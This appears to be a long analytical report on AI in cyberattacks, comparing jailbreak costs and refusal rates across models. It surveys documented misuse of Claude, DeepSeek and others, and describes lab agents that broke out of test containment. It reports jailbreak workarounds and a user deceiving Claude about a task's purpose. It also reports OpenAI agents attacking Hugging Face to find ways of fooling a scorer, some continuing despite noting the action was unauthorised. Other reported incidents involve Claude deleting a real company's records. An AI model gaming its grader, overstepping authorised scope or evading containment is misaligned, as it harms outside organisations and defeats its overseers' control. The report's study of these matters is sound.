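A model can refuse most hacking requests in one test and none in another. CAISI sent 30 requests for help with hacking to GLM-5.2, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench without an openly malicious purpose. A refusal rate measured on requests that state a bad purpose is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will do the work an attacker wants.

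CAISI ran these tests on its own servers without retraining the model. It describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone running the model privately can do more than send it requests.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using methods they call simple, and report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, the three methods were each tried 50 times and worked in 64%, 92% and 100% of cases. Only the first could be tried on Claude, because the other two require access that Anthropic does not give its customers. Claude was therefore protected both by its refusals and by Anthropic's limits on access.

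Moonshot's models have weaker safeguards against misuse. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's cyber tasks, and AISI did not need to modify or jailbreak it.

American closed models also vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested four of them in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak. It defined this as a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that finding a universal jailbreak for either would probably cost more than $14,000.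 The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, it was $58 across all the fields and $24 for cyber alone.

FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and says that experts would find many more ways past the safeguards, so its figures are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. Even so, getting past Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards cost far less than removing GLM-5.3's refusals. But the comparison makes GLM-5.3 look safer than it is, because xAI can see the requests and fix the weakness, whereas once one person has modified GLM-5.3, that copy works for everyone who downloads it.

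### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried to use some of a closed developer's controls before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, which would end those controls. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen the safeguards. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that the company would at first limit the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users.

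A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. The researcher, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

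Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service but don't apply to downloaded copies of the model. The two-week delay could therefore help in two ways, by improving the trained refusals and by giving partners time to find and fix flaws. But the refusals turned out to be easy to bypass or remove, and two weeks is a short time to write and install fixes. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reported.

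The plan had another weakness. DeepLearning.AI's article, written when the GLM-5.3 weights had not yet been released, reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic later used the smaller model to turn a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits.

Anthropic has described GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that Anthropic's report does not mention the delay, and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to Anthropic's products. But the delay is compatible with Anthropic's description, because Z.ai could work hard on safeguards for two weeks and still publish a model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

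### What an attack costs to run

GLM-5.3, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, is too large for an ordinary computer. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, and CAISI ran its predecessor on data-centre chips. Attackers can rent machines with such chips or pay a hosting company to run the model. But a hosting company could monitor its customers, as Z.ai can monitor its own, so attackers who want full privacy need to control the hardware.

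The open-weight models cost little to run. In July, AISI estimated that 100 million tokens, its limit for one attempt at a cyber range, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. AISI cautions that real costs may differ, since it did not run the open-weight models through their developers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

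A better model can be cheaper for an attacker who has access to it, even if each attempt costs more. If an $85 attempt works six times in ten, each success costs about $142, while a $46 attempt that works once in ten costs $460 per success. These success rates are only illustrative.

By the end of 2026, open-weight models were succeeding often enough for this to matter less. AISI put the cost of each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42, though Martin notes that it gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. Anthropic's Chrome exploit with GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Vonk. Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The researcher was an expert, and a novice might not have known which bug to choose or what to do with the result.

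### When American models are the larger usable threat

Results on the 32-step range "The Last Ones" can be used to estimate how effective access controls must be to cancel out a lead in ability. The two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten.

Let *a* be the share of attempted attacks in which the attacker gets unrestricted use of the American model, and suppose the other attempts fail. The model that succeeded six times in ten then has a success rate of 0.6*a* over all attempts. Attackers can always get unrestricted use of Kimi K3 now that its weights are public, so its rate stays at 0.1. The American model is the larger usable threat when 0.6*a* is greater than 0.1, so *a* must be above 1/6, or about 17%. For the model that succeeded seven times in ten, the break-even point is 1/7, or about 14%.

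Nobody has measured *a*, which must differ between attackers. It may be close to zero for a criminal with an ordinary Fable account and close to one for someone who has stolen a login from a vetted organisation. Long attacks favour the provider because it can intervene at every step. Suppose the safeguards miss 95% of harmful steps, each step is independent, and a single catch ends the attack. An attacker would then get through all 32 steps only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If the safeguards miss 94%, the figure falls to 14%. So even poor safeguards could bring an American model down to the break-even point, unless attackers can try again after a refusal or spread the work over several accounts.

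With the newer models, the same sum gives very different answers.

| Simulated network | American model | Chinese model | Access needed for the American model to be the larger threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | best two: 6 and 7 of 10 | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | more than 14–17% |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | impossible (more than 150%) |
| Doing Life, harder version | Mythos 5: none | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 success | impossible |
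| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none | any access at all |

On the two versions of Doing Life, Mythos 5 would not be a larger usable threat than Kimi K3.1 Pro even if Anthropic gave it to everyone. If the two models are really equal, Mythos 5 would need 100% access to match Kimi. On Zero Energy, however, Kimi never got in, so a single attacker with unrestricted use of GPT-6.2 Astra would add more danger than any number with Kimi. Which country's models are the larger usable threat therefore depends on the target. For small, ordinary networks, it was the Chinese open-weight model by December 2026. For carefully designed networks, it was OpenAI's newest models, to the extent that attackers could get access to them.

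The percentages are rough. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. That range would put the first break-even point anywhere from under 1% to over 60%.

The sum also treats the two models as alternatives, although an attacker can use both, giving the American model the steps that its safeguards allow and the Chinese model the rest. It counts successes but leaves out the number of attackers, the value of their targets, how they first got into the network, and the risk of being caught. A failed attempt with a closed model leaves a record that the provider can use to ban the attacker or warn the victim, while one with a private copy does not. The sum also doesn't account for active defenders, which none of these networks had.

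### Whether openness or nationality is the danger

If the danger comes from a model's openness, an American open-weight model should be as worrying as an equally capable Chinese one. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best test of this. In an earlier CAISI comparison, it beat Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on the Cybench hacking puzzles but lost by 42.2 to 50.5 on CVE-Bench, another cyber test. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had under 5% of the Hugging Face downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age. OpenAI was arguably supplying the public with more usable hacking capability than Moonshot at that time, and neither company could recall its model. The leading open-weight models in the 2026 tests are Chinese because of which models companies chose to publish.

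Closed Chinese models fit the premise less well, because keeping a model closed makes effective safeguards possible but the developer still has to build them. UK AISI / CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, while Moonshot still controlled access to the model, and its safeguards stopped nothing. Faisal reports that AISI also accessed Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own interface, where the company could have filtered the requests. Grok 4.5 shows that an American company can also keep a model closed and safeguard it poorly.

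The premise still holds in one respect, which is that publication is irreversible. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed, so xAI could protect later users of Grok 4.5. Z.ai cannot do the same for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Lawfare's columnist is therefore right that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" when the models are published, but goes too far in saying the same of closed ones. For closed models, the gap between $24 and more than $14,000 suggests that a developer's effort makes a large difference, at least against attackers without much skill.

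Nationality could still matter for other reasons, such as a government's power over a developer, but these tests cannot measure those effects. They cover only two closed Chinese models, both from Moonshot, which is too few to show whether Chinese companies in general take less care.

Counting possible attacks leaves out the benefits of open weights. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders secure their systems. In a test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.3 found flaws in code about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, at a cost of $0.15 per real flaw compared with $1.04 for Claude. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports low overall scores for both models, about 24%, so neither could replace a thorough review. But volunteers who maintain free software often have no security budget, and Z.ai has offered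 to have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. AISI's own researchers also rely on published weights for some of their safety work.

These benefits do not cancel the risk, because publishing a model lets attackers search for flaws just as cheaply, starting the same day. Defenders get a head start only if they have a better closed model or if the developer delays publication, as Z.ai did.

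## Which models attackers have been found using

Attackers have used both American and Chinese models in real break-ins, sometimes in the same campaign. The most damaging well-documented cases involve American models, mainly Anthropic's Claude. But closed models are easier to monitor, so a count of known cases is a poor guide to which models attackers use most.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

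In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack around 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write code and run commands on a computer. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* reports that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that several break-ins succeeded. People chose the targets and took over at important points.

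Anthropic's staff described the division of labour more fully in June, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They reported that Claude explored the victims' networks, collected login details, used them to reach further systems and packaged tens of thousands of records, and that a person then directed the final download.

The original disclosure contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses) that let other defenders check their own systems for the same attacker. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from an Israeli security company, reports that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for this reason, and that only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the campaign. Others questioned the word "autonomous", and CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI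 attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the campaign still needed a lot of human work.

These doubts mostly concern how much Claude did and who was giving the orders. There is much less reason to doubt that the model was Claude, because the requests went through Anthropic's servers. The company benefits from an account in which its product is powerful and its monitoring works, but the same account describes foreign spies using that product.

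### Anthropic's banned accounts

The largest body of evidence on any developer's models also comes from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

The accounts mostly used Claude for preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used it to develop malware, while only 54 had used it for "lateral movement", which means moving between machines inside a network. The study also gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, what the model could contribute, and the actual or possible impact. GTG-1002 scored 100, and the average was 46.8. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although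 Anthropic says better detection may have contributed.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic infers that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found a larger difference between beginners and experts. The malicious tools beginners made with AI were limited and had limited success, while advanced users got sophisticated results. The findings are compatible because Anthropic counted the techniques people used Claude for, not how well they worked.

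The study is good evidence that hundreds of accounts sought Claude's help with hacking, but much weaker evidence of harm, since the risk score includes damage that might have happened. It also includes only banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about, so they may not be typical even of the accounts it banned.

### Criminals who relied on American models

In the strongest single case, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The breach affected tax records, patient files, the civil registry and electoral systems. Researchers recovered the attacker's records from servers the attacker controlled. The records contained 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to run 5,317 commands, about five per prompt.

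Claude recognised the requests as hacking and at first refused them. Check Point Research reports that the attacker then found a workaround that carried over into later sessions. GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the attacker used its output to give Claude new tasks. The case makes Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more believable, because evidence from outside Anthropic shows a similar method working.

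In April 2026 researchers published details of Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation that had been running since September 2025 and had broken into more than 900 systems. They had found one of its servers exposed on the internet, with signs that the operator used Claude to understand and repair the scanning software and to pick out the most valuable victims. The operator used Claude through Anthropic's standard service, and the researchers documented no jailbreak. The scanner broke into the systems and Claude helped the person running it, so not all 900 break-ins should be counted as harm done by Claude.

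Bissa also collected other people's login keys for AI services, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. An attacker using a stolen key looks like a legitimate customer, so even the developer of a closed model that notices misuse may blame the wrong person.

A third operation, EvilTokens, sells phishing tools to other criminals, who need no knowledge of AI to use them. It uses Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, to read stolen emails and draft fraudulent ones. The models are hosted by Groq, a company unconnected with xAI's Grok. EvilTokens uses OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini only for translation, a task that looks harmless. Check Point Research interprets this as a deliberate attempt to keep the riskiest work off OpenAI's more closely monitored service. The case fits neither side's argument well, because the model used for most of the harmful work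 was American and open-weight.

### Chinese state groups and DeepSeek

The main evidence about Chinese models comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hackers. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story from August 2026, reports the company's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but says DeepSeek's models are generally popular with Chinese hackers. It obtained scripts and logs showing government-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations.

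It gave three examples. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits. Another, Teleboyi, used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model, "likely" DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

Much of this is routine work, which fits Saxe's prediction that attackers would gain most from a model that helps with many ordinary tasks. TeamT5 says DeepSeek is popular because it is cheap, reasonably capable and weakly safeguarded. TeamT5 had seen no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. If so, these groups may care less about how well the best Chinese model scores on a hacking test than about the price of an adequate one.

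The claim that attacks doubled needs more support. The report gives no starting number or time period, and it doesn't compare these groups with similar groups that didn't use AI. Attacks could have increased because the groups hired more people or received new orders. A count of attacks also doesn't measure how many succeeded.

Chinese hackers use American models too. In the same story, TeamT5 describes a group called Slime22 that used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company, after deceiving Claude about the purpose of the work. Another Taiwanese company, CyCraft, found thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive belonging to a Chinese business that sold hacking software. The screenshots showed that the business's staff had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The business sold to at least four hacking groups, and the activity of one overlapped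 with that of a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

One campaign used both American and Chinese models. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, exploit scripts and the attackers' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rework exploits and write phishing pages. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan government complaints service. Their other targets included Taiwanese companies and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia. A tally of attacks by the model's country of origin would have to count this campaign twice or divide it arbitrarily.

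### The attacker in Zhuhai

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published the most detailed account of an attacker using a Chinese model. A Chinese-speaking person in Zhuhai, China, had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, free software that lets a model use tools and act by itself, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The attacker tried to break into more than 460 targets, working both by hand and with AI.

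DeepSeek chose what to attack but did not break into any systems. It first looked for a flaw in one product, found that the only vulnerable system was set up in a way that blocked the attack, and moved on to another product. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 copies of the second product exposed in China and found three running a vulnerable version, but failed to break into them. The person using it had more success with manual attacks, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

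Unit 42 says the AI narrowly failed and would have succeeded against less carefully configured targets. That is plausible, but the harm Unit 42 confirmed came from the manual work. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the researchers considered the trend more important than the result.

The attacker had also experimented with American tools. The attacker used Claude Code only for connection tests, but OpenAI's Codex had access to the folders where the attacker was developing exploits. Unit 42 could not recover the Codex conversations, but it calls the link between those folders and the successful attacks "notable", so an American model may have contributed to those attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 contacted it, OpenAI had also disabled an account it believed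 belonged to the attacker.

The attacker used the model through DeepSeek's own service, not on a private machine. Unit 42 learned of the campaign because the AI agent, told to start a file server, accidentally put the attacker's whole working folder on the internet.

### The unidentified model in Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on an Asian government in which up to eight AI agents worked together for four days in July. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. They also targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream found the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files.

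Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack on government agencies in July but described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). How independently the agents worked is less certain than the attack itself, because Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Even Dream says that such a system needs careful adjustment by people.

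The attacker was probably Chinese. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the tool's internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. But neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm where the attack came from.

Nobody has publicly identified the model the hackers used. CyberScoop reported that they used "open-source artificial intelligence models", but the open-source components that Dream named, Hermes and OpenClaw, are frameworks for running models. Both frameworks can run American or Chinese models. The attacker in Zhuhai used Hermes with DeepSeek, and the operator of Bissa Scanner used OpenClaw with Claude. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the frameworks and "large language models" without naming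 a model.

An exploit found without the attacker's files can be even harder to trace to a model, because code can look machine-written without showing which model wrote it. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and said it believed someone had built it with AI.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

Most of the large cases became public because of files that the attackers left behind.

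| Case | Models identified | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Mexican government | Claude, GPT-4.1 | Files on the attacker's servers |
| Bissa Scanner | Claude | An exposed server |
| Chinese hacking-software business | ChatGPT | A public shared drive |
| Campaign found by Hunt.io | Claude, DeepSeek | Files on 13 servers |
| Attacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek, possibly Codex | A server exposed by the AI agent |
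| Taiwanese government | None | An online archive |

Attackers can make this kind of mistake with any model, but monitoring by the developer adds cases for only some models. It produced the GTG-1002 disclosure, all 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, and the company's September 2026 report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to hunt for flaws.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose attackers run 1,000 campaigns with American closed models and 1,000 with Chinese models. American developers notice 10% of the campaigns on their services and publish half of those, which makes 50 public cases. Chinese developers publish nothing. Outside researchers find 1% of all campaigns through attackers' mistakes, which adds 10 cases for each country's models. The public knows of 60 cases involving American models and 10 involving Chinese ones, so American models account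 for six in seven known cases even though attackers used both equally.

If attackers had instead run 3,000 campaigns with Chinese models, researchers would have found 30, still only half the number of known cases involving American models. At these detection rates, the two counts would be equal only if attackers used Chinese models six times as often as American ones.

Some of this bias comes from company policy and could be corrected. Suppose 400 of the original 1,000 Chinese-model campaigns went through the developers' own services, and Chinese developers noticed and published cases at the same rate as American ones. This would add 20 cases, raising the Chinese total from 10 to 30. That would still be half the American total, because the other 600 campaigns ran on machines that no developer could monitor.

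DeepSeek can report on both its hosted web service and the programming interface that businesses use. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy from December 2026 under which the company will approve a model for its hosted services separately from publishing the weights. DeepSeek could report misuse of the hosted services without giving up open weights.

Real detection rates are unknown, and some biases inflate the count of Chinese models. TeamT5 and CyCraft are Taiwanese companies, and the hackers who attack Taiwan are often Chinese and have easy access to Chinese models. Researchers who mostly studied criminals in Europe or Latin America might come across DeepSeek less often. Multiplying the number of cases involving Chinese models by six, or by any other number, would therefore not correct the count.

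### Would a shift to Chinese models blind investigators?

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an essay for the news site The Insider, argues that the missing information is part of the threat. Kang Lee, of the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, writes that Chinese models attract hackers because they are cheap and weakly safeguarded. Their developers do not report criminal use, so attacks that rely on them are harder to trace and stop than attacks that rely on Claude or ChatGPT. Lee considers TeamT5's finding more important than the attack on Taiwan because it shows how AI could change who can see an attacker.

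The events in Zhuhai support much of this. OpenAI noticed the attacker and disabled an account without outside help, but the DeepSeek part of the campaign became public by accident. A developer that monitors its service can also act during an attack, while researchers who find an abandoned server usually arrive too late. Check Point Research reports that victims' own defences discovered none of the operations it described. An attacker who runs a private model and makes no mistakes might therefore leave investigators very little evidence.

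But developer monitoring revealed only one of the seven cases in the table. If attackers stopped using American models, investigators would still find exposed servers, recover files and study the damage to victims' systems. Attacks that use AI may even leave more evidence. Unit 42 points out that the Zhuhai attacker's agent created evidence that manual hacking would not have left.

American companies' monitoring also misses a lot of misuse. The attacker in Mexico worked for about seven weeks, and Bissa Scanner's operator used Claude without having to bypass any safeguards that researchers could document. Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection in the activity it studied and that most attackers persuaded models to comply without sophisticated methods. If attackers shifted to Chinese models, investigators would therefore lose less than if American companies caught most misuse.

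Nobody has measured how far attackers have shifted, either. TeamT5's chief analyst says that Western models remain "highly sought-after" although their safeguards take more effort to bypass. On the forums that Check Point Research tracks, some criminals recommend commercial models and say the restrictions are easy to remove, while others prefer to run open models themselves to avoid monitoring.

Lee's argument also combines two problems, openness and nationality. A private copy of Meta's Llama is as invisible as one of DeepSeek, so the problem with downloaded models is their openness. The developer's nationality matters more when the attacker uses the developer's own service. OpenAI confirmed details of the Zhuhai attacker's activity to Unit 42, but a Chinese company has little reason to help Taiwanese investigators find hackers who work for the Chinese state. Lee's argument is therefore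 strongest when applied to those hackers.

### What the known cases establish about harm

American closed models have contributed to serious harm despite their safeguards. The recovered records from Mexico are enough to establish this without relying on Anthropic's claims about GTG-1002. They support the misuse argument against American labs, but the models involved were on general sale and were not the most powerful in existence. Restricting Mythos to vetted partners would not have stopped the attacker in Mexico, who used an ordinary coding tool.

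Attackers also use Chinese models, but there is less evidence of what those models have added to the damage. In the Zhuhai campaign, DeepSeek failed to break into anything by itself. In the campaign that Hunt.io found, the attackers also used Claude. TeamT5 reported more attacks but didn't say how many succeeded. The Mexican case is better evidence that AI made a difference, because one person did what Check Point Research compares to the work of an advanced team, but nobody knows how far that person would have got with DeepSeek.

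Nearly all the known cases also began before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, and none is publicly known to have involved that model or Kimi K3.1 Pro. They are evidence about a period when attackers who wanted a very capable model had stronger reasons to choose an American one than they do now.

These cases cannot support a reliable estimate of each country's share of the harm. A better estimate would start with a random sample of break-ins and establish which model, if any, the attacker used in each. That would avoid overrepresenting monitored models, but it would be difficult. Check Point Research says that commands run by AI look much like the work of a skilled person, so the victim's records may not show that a model was involved.

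## Break-ins caused by American labs' own models

Some break-ins happen unintentionally when a developer gives its own model a task, usually a hacking test, and the model attacks a real organisation while trying to complete it. AISI had an incident like this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authorised scope in internal research, as well as from deliberate misuse.

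Developers with the strongest unreleased models face this danger first. They test a new model before anyone else can use it, and switch off the usual safeguards to measure its full ability. As Toner argues, vetting customers cannot prevent an accident at this stage. The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed American law, has a similar gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, its sponsors cited the July incident as an example of the danger when they introduced it, but the bill would require companies to report incidents only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during structured testing, so the requirement would not have covered that incident.

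### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may be unsolvable. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part and was running without its usual safeguards.

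The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but the containment failed. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

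OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the test's solutions, but the independent researchers found that they were mainly looking for clues about the scoring. The models had already worked out how to produce the flags. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for information that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

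A critic quoted in Scientific American objects to calling this "going rogue", saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The objection is partly fair, because OpenAI had removed safeguards and set tasks that rewarded persistence. But OpenAI had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. The agents could therefore recognise the limit at least some of the time, but most did not respect it.

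Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories and obtained login details and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, and that they ran potentially destructive cloud commands only as simulations.

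Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and verified that its published software was clean. It still had to rebuild machines and replace stolen credentials. The known damage was smaller than in the Mexican government break-ins, where a person using American models took tax records and patient files. But in this incident, a company's models broke into another company without anyone directing them to.

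### Missed warnings and OpenAI's changes

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the activity, and the company published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff began investigating after an alert on their own network on 19 July, and connected the attack to OpenAI's models on 20 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

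OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, agents caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, blocked the weaknesses it had identified and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access the next day.

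After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It isolated its tests more strictly and began requiring automated monitors to read its stronger models' reasoning during tests. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

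OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using lessons from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack. In a separate test, running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This supports the view that the danger is much greater inside the lab than in the product.

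In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the independent investigators, calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle" because models will keep getting better at finding holes in them.

### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

To investigate the break-in, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried frontier models on their providers' servers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) relays a CNBC interview in which Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said that Anthropic's Fable 5 was one of these models.

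Hugging Face then used AI agents running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model privately also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in-house.

GLM-5.2 was useful here because it was capable enough without having to be the best model at hacking, did not refuse the work and could run privately. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

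OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident. That should help in future incidents, although Hugging Face would still have to send sensitive evidence to an outside provider to use a hosted model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open, so the models did not need to escape the test environment.

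In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real company's website had the same name. The model attacked the real company and obtained login details and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

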